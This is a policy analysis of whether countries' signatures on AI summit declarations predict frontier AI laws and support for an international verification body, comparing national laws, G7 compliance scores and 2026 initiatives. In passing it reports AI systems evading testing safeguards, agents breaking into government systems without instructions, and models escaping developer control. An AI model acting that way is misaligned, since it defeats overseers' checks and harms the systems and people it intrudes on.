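Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025. Officials had prepared the draft in less than three months, according to IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*, while Brazil's bill was in its third year. In the government news service VGP's translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk before putting them into use, and notify the science ministry of any rated medium or high. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before going into service. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities,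 who can also order a recall.

The Vietnamese law sets no threshold of training compute and no separate duties for frontier developers. It mentions general-purpose models only as something for the state to build, fund or promote. It defines a high-risk system as one "capable of causing significant harm" to life, health or national security, which could in principle cover a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. But the prime minister draws up the list of high-risk systems, and the criteria include the sector in which a system is used and the number of people it reaches. These criteria suit hospital software better than a general-purpose model. The definition of a serious incident covers events during a system's operation, so it might not include a model escaping its developer's control in training.

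The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls Vietnam's law a clear case of the "Brussels effect", in which other countries adopt European rules. The law's three risk levels resemble the EU's. But if Vietnam copied the EU, it took the chapters on uses of AI and left out the duties for models with systemic risk, which are the EU rules closest to the Bletchley Declaration.

Kazakhstan's AI law entered into force on 18 January 2026 (Mammadov, 2026, *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law*). Owners of AI systems of any size must manage the risks of their systems, including those from foreseeable misuse, and update their assessment at least once a year. Under the unofficial English text of the law (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025, *On Artificial Intelligence*), a system is high-risk if its disruption or shutdown could cause an emergency or seriously damage defence, the economy or people's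 lives. This test suits software that runs a power grid, but it fits frontier AI badly because the Seoul ministers were worried about models that are capable enough to help a terrorist or that people can't shut down.

The Kazakh drafters considered loss of control. They also classified systems by autonomy, with the highest class covering systems whose decisions a person cannot correct or cancel. The law neither bans these systems nor specifies how to make them safe, and leaves the rules for them to other laws. It also defines an AI model as a product for "specialized tasks", which does not fit general-purpose models well.

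Taiwan resembles the signatories most closely. It is a rich democracy, and its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. It did not attend the Bletchley summit, though China did. Its legislature passed the AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and the law took effect on 14 January 2026. The law has only 20 clauses, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*. Li and Hsiung, in the law firm White & Case's tracker *AI Watch*, say that it places no obligations on the private sector.

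Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* lists seven principles for the government's promotion of AI, along with subsidies, tax incentives and dedicated budgets. The ministry also promised a framework to help the authorities in each sector assess risks and write their own rules, and has issued a first version, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The framework could lead to binding duties, but it classifies AI by purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose to assess.

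South Korea is the best match for Taiwan among the signatories, and its AI Basic Act took effect eight days after Taiwan's. Korea signed every summit text and has a duty aimed at the largest models, while Taiwan signed none and has no such duty. But Japan signed every text too, and its law is about as undemanding as Taiwan's. Korea also differs from Taiwan in having hosted a summit and in having several companies that train their own large models.

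### Counting the laws

The table puts these cases beside the other signatories.

| Jurisdiction | Signed at Bletchley | Main rules on AI | Frontier law in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | yes | EU AI Act | yes |
| The EU's other 21 members | only through the EU | EU AI Act | yes |
| South Korea | yes | AI Basic Act | yes, with small fines and none before 2027 |
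| United States | yes | presidential orders and a voluntary accord | not nationally; California, New York and Illinois have passed one |
| United Kingdom | yes | existing regulators | no; a clause is before Parliament |
| Australia, Canada | yes | existing laws and voluntary measures | no; both dropped a proposal |
| Japan | yes | AI promotion law | no |
| China | yes | rules on public generative AI services | no |
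| India | yes | guidelines | no |
| Brazil | yes | bill in the lower house | no |
| The other thirteen signatories | yes | mostly guidance and strategies in 2024 and 2025 | unclear |
| Vietnam | no | AI law | no |
| Kazakhstan | no | AI law | no |
| Taiwan | no | AI Basic Act | no |

At least seven of the 28 Bletchley countries (25%) have a frontier law in force, while none of the three non-signatories (Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Taiwan) does. Six of the seven have the law because of a single EU decision. If the EU counts as one jurisdiction and the thirteen unclear cases have no frontier law, two of 23 signatories (9%) have one. If those two laws were distributed at random among all 26 jurisdictions, there would be a 78% chance that none of the three non-signatories had one. A gap like the one in the table would therefore be likely even if signing had no effect.

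The result is weak evidence because it depends heavily on how the EU is classified. The EU signed as a body, but its other 21 members did not sign in their own names, although the AI Act applies there too. Counting them as non-signatories would be unreasonable, but it would reverse the result, with three times as many frontier laws outside the list of Bletchley signatories as on it.

The table's sample of three non-signatories is also biased, because it includes only states that legislated. Other non-signatories have legislated too, such as Peru, which passed a law promoting AI in July 2023. A fair comparison would start with states that resembled the signatories in 2023 but were not invited, perhaps Argentina, Malaysia and South Africa, and record what each did or did not do.

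Even that would not remove the host's influence. Britain invited governments partly because they mattered to AI, and such governments have more reason to regulate it and more officials to do so. Governments decide for themselves whether to join a treaty, but the UK did much of the selecting at Bletchley, so a higher rate of frontier AI laws among signatories might only reflect which countries it invited. The selection also left almost no comparable states outside, since most governments with a sizeable AI company at home attended.

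Most signatories have no frontier developer to regulate. A frontier law in Rwanda would place duties on companies that have no office there and could easily withdraw their products, so the lack of one is weak evidence of how worried the Rwandan government is. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, have no national frontier law, while the EU and South Korea are largely regulating companies based in those two countries. Whether a government has much to lose from a frontier law therefore seems at least as important as whether it signed.

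### What the refusals in Paris foretold

If signatures provide almost no evidence about domestic policy because nearly every state signs, a refusal should be informative. The obvious test is the American and British refusals to sign the Paris statement in February 2025.

The American refusal to sign was consistent with the deregulation that followed, and Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. But President Trump had already repealed the reporting duty, so the direction of policy was public knowledge. The refusal also would not have helped anyone predict that the same administration would use export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

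Britain's refusal to sign was a worse guide to its domestic policy. Its safety institute kept the largest known budget of any such body, although the refusal could have been read as a loss of interest in AI risk. The refusal was a better guide to legislation, since ministers were holding back their frontier AI bill at about the same time, reportedly to stay in step with Washington. Perhaps Britain refused to sign for the same reason. If so, the refusal reflected its relations with the United States and was very little evidence of its view of catastrophic risk.

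Refusing to sign a summit statement is evidence that a government does not take catastrophic AI risk seriously only if nearly all governments that do would have signed. The Paris statement left out severe risk, so governments worried about it had no special reason to sign, and two governments could refuse for opposite reasons.

All seven Bletchley countries with a frontier law signed in Paris, but this is weak evidence that signing is linked to legislation. Six of the seven are EU members, including France, the host, and Canada and Australia also signed but dropped their proposals.

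The American and British refusals to sign in Paris were a poor guide even to what the two governments would sign next. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, notes that four months later Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, agreed to the AI statement at the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, along with the leaders who had signed in Paris. He counts 47 commitments in that statement, eight of which recognised any risks. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* observed that the governance of leading models was mostly absent from the discussions. Both governments later endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

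### The G7 compliance scores

John Kirton is a member of the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, which has graded governments on their summit promises since 1996. His paper is much more optimistic than the sources above. He reports that G7 members have kept their AI commitments at an average rate of 92%, compared with 78% for commitments on all subjects, and concludes that what the leaders promise together "their governments then do back home".

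After each summit, the group's analysts choose some "priority" commitments and apply a standard coding manual (Rapson and Kirton, 2024). For the Kananaskis summit, they chose 20 of the leaders' 148 commitments and searched public documents and news reports for what each member did between 18 June 2025 and 1 June 2026. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*). The analysts average the scores, add one and halve the result to get a percentage, so the overall Kananaskis average of +0.61 becomes 80%.

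The percentages are converted from the average of members' marks, so a score of 88% does not mean that members kept 88% of a promise. On the commitment to support the adoption of AI by small firms, the EU and five countries got full marks and Japan and the United States got partial marks, which averages +0.75, or 88%. The score would have been the same if seven members had complied fully and one had done the opposite of what it promised.

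The larger problem is that Kirton's 92% is based on assessments of only four of the 127 commitments G7 leaders made on AI and quantum technology between 2018 and 2025.

| Summit | AI commitment assessed | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | promote retraining for people at risk of being left behind | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | keep exploring ways to share AI research and best practices | 100% |
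| Cornwall, 2021 | try to rally partners around an "open and human centric approach" to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | have ministers set up a working group to discuss generative AI | 100% |

The last three promises would be hard to break, like the easy music played by the orchestras that Downs and colleagues imagined. Only the retraining promise required a government to spend much money, and it scored below the G7's average for all subjects. None of the four required a government to impose any duty on a frontier developer.

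At their 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the G7 leaders agreed to build on the results of the Seoul summit and to coordinate their AI institutes more closely. These commitments were better material for the analysts, but the AI commitment listed for assessment in the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) was about AI and work. The two AI commitments from Kananaskis that the group graded concerned small firms and energy supply.

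The scores also do not match what governments did about frontier AI. The EU, which has the strictest frontier law, came first in the Kananaskis ranking with 95%. Canada came second with 93%, in the same year that it gave up its AI bill, and Britain, which has no frontier law, came third with 90%. France, which hosted the Paris summit, tied on 73% with the United States, which refused to sign the summit's statement. Over a longer period, Scott's *G7 France* ranks Britain first in the G7 on 22 commitments about digital technology, with 90%. A government can keep most of its summit promises without promising or doing anything about catastrophic risk.

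The G7 scores also cannot show whether signatories act more than other states, because every G7 member signed at Bletchley. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024), from the group's sister project, the G20 Research Group, is more promising. It grades a commitment to work together on sharing AI's benefits and reducing its risks, and four G20 members (Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa) were not at Bletchley. Comparing their scores with those of the 15 member countries that were there would take an afternoon. However, the comparison would include only four states that were absent, the commitment is vaguely worded, and Mexico signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement the year after Bletchley.

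### What a direct test would have to record

White & Case's tracker describes each country's AI rules in prose, and Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counts laws that mention AI. Such a count gives a law that funds AI lessons in schools the same weight as the Korean duty on the largest models. Neither these sources nor the G7 scores test whether governments that endorse statements about catastrophic AI risk go on to regulate it more often than governments that do not.

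A data set that could do so would need to cover similar states whether or not they had signed or legislated. For each state, it would record when any AI law was first drafted and when it passed, because the EU, Korean and Brazilian texts were all under way before November 2023. It would also record whether the law puts duties on developers of the most capable models, what risks those duties cover and what happens to a company that ignores them. It would have to treat the EU as one decision, and separate states that have frontier developers from those that only use their products. Nearly all the cases would be states that only use the products. Only a handful of governments, almost all of them signatories, have frontier developers, and for those a careful history of each country will probably always be better evidence than a rate.

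## Whether past signatures predict support for an international AI body

In late 2026 governments had two chances to endorse something firmer than the summit texts. In September the leaders of Norway and Finland asked UN members to consider an international institution that could help verify AI rules, and in November France gathered signatures for common testing and incident reports. Unlike the Bletchley list, which every government at that summit signed, the new lists can separate willing governments from reluctant ones because most governments have not signed them.

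### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations in New York on 21 September 2026. Neither country had signed the Bletchley Declaration in its own name. The full text is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories first describe AI as an extremely powerful technology that could improve lives, and then warn of serious risks to safety and security. They cite recent cases in which AI systems evaded testing safeguards and broke into outside systems, and they make three requests:

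- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluators.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI models cross thresholds of capability.

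None of the four summits had proposed a body like the one in the third request, but the leaders asked UN members only to "explore" it. They also asked companies for "mandatory" testing without saying who would mandate it. No leader promised to pass a law. The Call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026).

The launch list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Støre said that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, texted back "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Carney was already discussing AI rules with the French president at about that time and has proposed his own "technology stability" body, so he may have replied quickly because he was convinced. But governments rarely agree that quickly to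 something that will demand much of them.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, many by video. They discussed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that the French presidency published. Governments and companies signed this declaration, which is separate from the Paris summit statement of February 2025.

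The signed version, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is much more detailed than the Call for Control. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Outsiders can check some of these promises, for example by seeing whether a public store of test results appears, but they could not check the "risk-based policies" of Bletchley.

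The governments were vaguer about international arrangements. They said they would align their reporting of incidents and explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", but they did not ask for an international institution. Under the declaration, national authorities would set or recognise the safety standards and oversee them.

The Dutch page lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by the next day (Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

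France, Japan and the UK signed the Paris Call but were not on the September list. Their absence could mean that they will accept common tests under national supervision but don't want an international institution, but leaders may also stay off somebody else's initiative because they want credit for their own. France was already preparing its own diplomatic push, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the week of the September launch that he wanted to broker a global agreement himself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Paris signatories also named the Call for Control among the efforts that laid the groundwork for theirs. Three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their governments' initiatives could reinforce cooperation (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent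 on Artificial Intelligence*). Britain's absence in September is therefore weak evidence that it opposes an international body.

### How well the Bletchley list predicted support

Ten of the 20 countries on the launch list of the Call for Control had signed at Bletchley: Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The table compares them with several other groups of countries.

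| Group | Countries | Backed the Call at launch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All UN members | 193 | 20 | 10% |
| Bletchley countries | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Other UN members | 165 | 10 | 6% |
| Bletchley countries in the OECD | 16 | 7 | 44% |
| Other OECD members | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Bletchley countries in the EU | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Other EU members | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| Nordic and Baltic countries | 8 | 6 | 75% |
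| Countries with a frontier law in force | 28 | 8 | 29% |

The odds of support are the number of supporters divided by the number of other countries. They are 20 to 173, or 0.12, for all UN members and 10 to 18, or 0.56, for Bletchley countries. By Bayes' rule, learning that a UN member signed at Bletchley therefore multiplies its odds of support by about 5, if nothing else is known about the country. The odds for Bletchley countries are about 8.6 times those for the other 165 UN members.

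The list remains open, but a few additions would hardly change the result. If France and Austria joined, support would rise to 11 of the 28 Bletchley countries and 11 of the other 165. A Bletchley signature would still multiply the starting odds of support by about 5, and the odds would be about 9 times as high for signatories as for other countries. The result is similar for the Paris Call. Five of the nine governments on the Dutch page had signed at Bletchley, so a signature multiplies the odds by about 4.4.

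A factor of 5 is surprisingly large, given that every country at the summit signed. Most of it probably comes from which countries Britain invited, since most of the other 165 are poorer and have smaller diplomatic services. Restricting the comparison to the 38 countries that belonged to the OECD in 2023 makes the two groups more alike and lowers the odds ratio from 8.6 to about 2. If support had been spread at random among those 38, the Bletchley group would have shown at least this much support about 24% of the time.

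The gap inside the EU is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce one as large only about 4% of the time. But the six EU countries that signed at Bletchley include the bloc's four most populous. Smaller members may have felt that Ursula von der Leyen's signature for the Commission covered them too.

Neighbours' positions predicted a country's position better than its own past signature did. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries (Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia and Norway) backed the Call, although none of the eight had signed at Bletchley in its own name. Simmons found the same regional pattern in how governments accepted currency rules. For the Call, the explanation may simply be which leaders are in direct contact with each other.

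Bletchley countries that also signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement were no more likely to back the Call. Nine of those 25 countries did, again 36%. One of the nine was Türkiye, which had signed neither of the later summit texts.

Domestic law did not predict support better than the signature either. Twenty-eight countries, the 27 EU members and South Korea, have a frontier law in force, and eight of them backed the Call. Australia and Canada backed it after dropping binding rules at home. This could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government refuses to regulate alone but still wants everyone to regulate together. A less flattering explanation is that a prime minister who has annoyed campaigners by abandoning a law can please them by endorsing a future institution, years before anyone asks for money or access.

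The 18 Bletchley countries that stayed out include the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India. None of the 20 countries that joined is home to a leading frontier developer. A signature helps somewhat in predicting which governments will support an institution, but it failed to predict the choices of the United States and China, the two countries that such an institution would most need to inspect.

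### What governments said at the United Nations

At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). When that many leaders mention a subject, the mention reveals very little about any one of them, so their specific proposals and objections are more useful.

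The United States objected most clearly. In his speech to the Assembly, Donald Trump said that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council two days after the Call's launch that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul but now rejects the kind of institution that the Call's supporters want to explore. Trump gave reporters his reason after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He could hold this view and still think AI very dangerous, so his position might change if the American lead shrank or a disaster made that lead seem less valuable.

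China took the opposite line in the same Security Council debate, where its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". Under consensus, any state can block a decision, and nothing in the remarks that The Irish Times quoted suggests that China would let foreigners test its models. China did not sign the Call for Control either. It has promoted a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded on 29 July. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, a Brussels Times opinion piece with little sympathy for Beijing, treats the organization as a move in the contest for AI dominance. Still, while the United States is certain to block global governance, China can praise it without risk, and so can smaller supporters of the Call.

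Singapore went further than the Call's text. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested that the UN consider a "framework convention on AI safeguards", following the UN's approach to climate change. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and a procedure for agreeing on stricter protocols later, as the Vienna Convention did for ozone. Singapore signed at Bletchley and signed both texts at Seoul, so it is the best example of a summit signatory moving towards a treaty. But Balakrishnan listed the convention among "all options", and Singapore's own rules on frontier AI are still voluntary.

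The UN also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a debate on AI before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. That made the discussion far more representative than the one at Bletchley. It also means that most of the governments that would vote on a UN treaty have barely begun to form a position, so past signatures can't help predict their positions.

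On 23 November, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risk with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Berliner Zeitung reported that Guterres wanted national approaches that work together rather than a single set of rules. The closing text was a political appeal without financial pledges, and there was no sign of support from Washington or Beijing. Guterres's term ends in December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the deadline.

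### Washington's other diplomacy

Trump and Xi met in Washington in the week of the Security Council debate and agreed on a hotline for alerting each other to high-risk AI incidents. Their governments also agreed to continue talks, which the Americans call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump said afterwards that the two leaders "didn't spend that much time" on AI.

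The hotline is modest, but each government risks something by using it, because a warning would reveal that one of its companies had lost control of a system. The hotline could also last longer than the goodwill from one meeting. The Soviet Union and the United States set up a hotline in June 1963, weeks before they concluded the first treaty limiting nuclear tests. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, while the American and Chinese governments have no draft limits on AI to return to.

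In June 2026 the US State Department published an AI declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains. The nearly three dozen countries that signed it committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

Norway, which leads the Call for Control, has also joined Pax Silica. Its trade minister described the benefits as economic security and value creation (the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*). Joining is not the same as signing the AI declaration, and a country can consistently want both secure chip supplies and tested models. But a country that depends on American chips has to consider what it would lose by pressing for an institution that Washington opposes. If Norway goes on pressing, that will be much better evidence of its support than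 the September text.

### From a declaration to a treaty

A government that acknowledges the risk still has several decisions to make before it is bound by a treaty that would be hard to leave. The table lists these decisions in rough order, though some governments take a later step first, such as allowing evaluators into a laboratory before passing any law.

| Step | What the government does | Who bears the cost | Texts that reach it |
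|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the risk | states that AI could cause severe harm | almost nobody | Bletchley Declaration, Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| Want rules | states that developers should meet common standards | ministers, if companies complain | Call for Control, Paris Call |
| Accept binding rules | takes on a duty under international law to impose the standards | developers, and later governments that want to change course | none |
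| Accept inspection at home | lets foreign or international experts check its laboratories | countries with frontier developers, which risk commercial and military secrets | none |
| Ratify | wins its legislature's consent and changes domestic law | leaders, who spend votes and time on it | none |

The Paris Call covers the second step more thoroughly than the Call for Control, since its signatories described tests, reports and shutdown mechanisms. The Call for Control has less detail on rules but points towards the fourth step, because an institution cannot verify anything without access. So far, Burnham's Manchester Compact would belong with the Paris Call.

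International inspection would demand far more of some countries than others. Iceland has no frontier laboratory, so it could accept inspection now with only some extra paperwork, while the United States would have to open the world's most valuable technology companies to foreigners. An Icelandic signature on a treaty is therefore no guide to what an American government would accept. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept international inspection of their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty and open only the sites they choose. An AI treaty could easily end up the same way, with the strictest duties on the states that have the least to inspect.

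Ratification would be a separate obstacle for the United States. The Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, or 67 votes if every senator is present. The Democrats won at least 56 seats in November, so even a president who wanted an AI treaty would need up to 11 Republican votes, and a leader's signature on any text doesn't show how those senators would vote.

Support could shrink quickly on the way to a treaty. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the governments at each stage would go on to the next. Of the ten Bletchley countries that backed the Call, five would accept binding rules, two or three would accept inspection, and one would ratify. The true shares could be higher, especially for countries without developers. But the factor of 5 applies only to support for exploring an institution, and it would be a mistake to extend it to ratifying a treaty.

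### The critics and the supporters' reply

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that campaigns on automated systems, described the Call for Control as a time-consuming distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that society was losing control of the companies, not of the technology, and that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on undisturbed. According to cash.ch, he wants the EU to enforce its existing law and the American government to use its anti-hacking laws. He said the irresponsible behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

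Spielkamp is right that a treaty could take years. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended those talks until 2028. The European Commission doesn't need a treaty to investigate a developer, and it has been able to fine model providers since August. But Spielkamp doesn't address the gaps in existing law. Hacking offences generally require intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent broke in without instructions. The American half of his plan also depends on an administration that prefers voluntary accords.

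The supporters' main reply is that no country can do this alone. "And because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation," wrote Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. That is a good argument for an international institution, but a poor reason to delay enforcement, since a government can enforce its own law while it negotiates. Von der Leyen, who signed the Call, leads the European Commission, which has the strongest enforcement powers. Its use of those powers over the next year or two will show whether Spielkamp was right to fear that diplomacy is replacing enforcement.

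According to Stanciuc, CeSIA, a French AI safety group, had a different complaint about the Paris Call. It thought the text was too weak and contained no shared limits on risk. The Seoul ministers had hoped to agree on such limits by February 2025. The Call for Control also relies on thresholds, because its proposed institution would convene states when a model crossed one, but it sets none. Without an agreed limit, a government that signs can always say that the time to act has not come.

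Defenders of the Paris Call can answer that a text with limits would have had fewer signatures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, along with Britain and Japan, and their cooperation on test results may be worth having now. This is a reasonable trade if the signatories put real findings in the shared repository. However, several of these companies already publish evaluations, so the commitment also resembles the easy music in the example by Downs and colleagues.

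In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued for enforcing the Paris Call by requiring companies to accept its principles before they get access to markets. On a smaller scale, Mottley wanted buyers like Barbados to be able to insist, as a condition of purchase, on the right to switch a system off. Both ideas rely on the power of customers, which could influence a developer in California without the consent of the American or Chinese government. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked in much the same way. But the Paris Call contains no market condition. Macron would need the agreement of the rest of the EU to impose one, and the American government would very likely treat it as a trade barrier.

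### Better evidence of treaty willingness

The best evidence would be a government opening its country's AI companies to foreign inspection. France could pass a law that lets evaluators from other countries test Mistral's models before release, and Canada could do the same for Cohere. The British clause on critical suppliers would not count, since only British officials would use it. Mistral and Cohere are not at the very front of the field, but inspection would still burden them, and a government that only wanted to appear concerned would have little reason to require it.

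A public vote would also help. The supporters of the Call could table a resolution in the General Assembly that opens negotiations, names a deadline and mentions inspection. Every state would have to vote for it, vote against it, abstain or stay away, so the record would include the refusals that a list of signatories leaves out. Votes on a resolution that only welcomes dialogue would reveal much less, because even a reluctant government could support one and diplomats often settle such texts without a vote.

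Funding is another fair test of support, particularly for countries with no laboratories to open to inspection. Guterres has proposed a global fund for building AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the Bridgetown text names no donors. A country that paid a stated share of a verification body's running costs would be giving up money it could have spent at home. Since the body doesn't exist, a government could begin by paying for a design study or lending staff to one.

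The leaders who signed the Call on 21 September did so before Kratsios spoke in the Security Council. The list is still open, and a government that joins now knows that the United States objects. If it also belongs to Pax Silica, it has more to lose by joining. Late additions are therefore slightly better evidence of support than the original signatures. If a supporter quietly withdrew under American pressure, that would be even better evidence of how deep the original support was.

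The first real use of the hotline between the United States and China would be more informative than another joint statement. If one government promptly reported an incident and answered the other's questions about what its model had done, it would be accepting a small amount of outside checking on its own territory. Neither has signed a text committing it to that much. If neither used the hotline in a year like 2026, when AI agents broke into government systems in several countries, that would suggest that neither is ready for inspectors.
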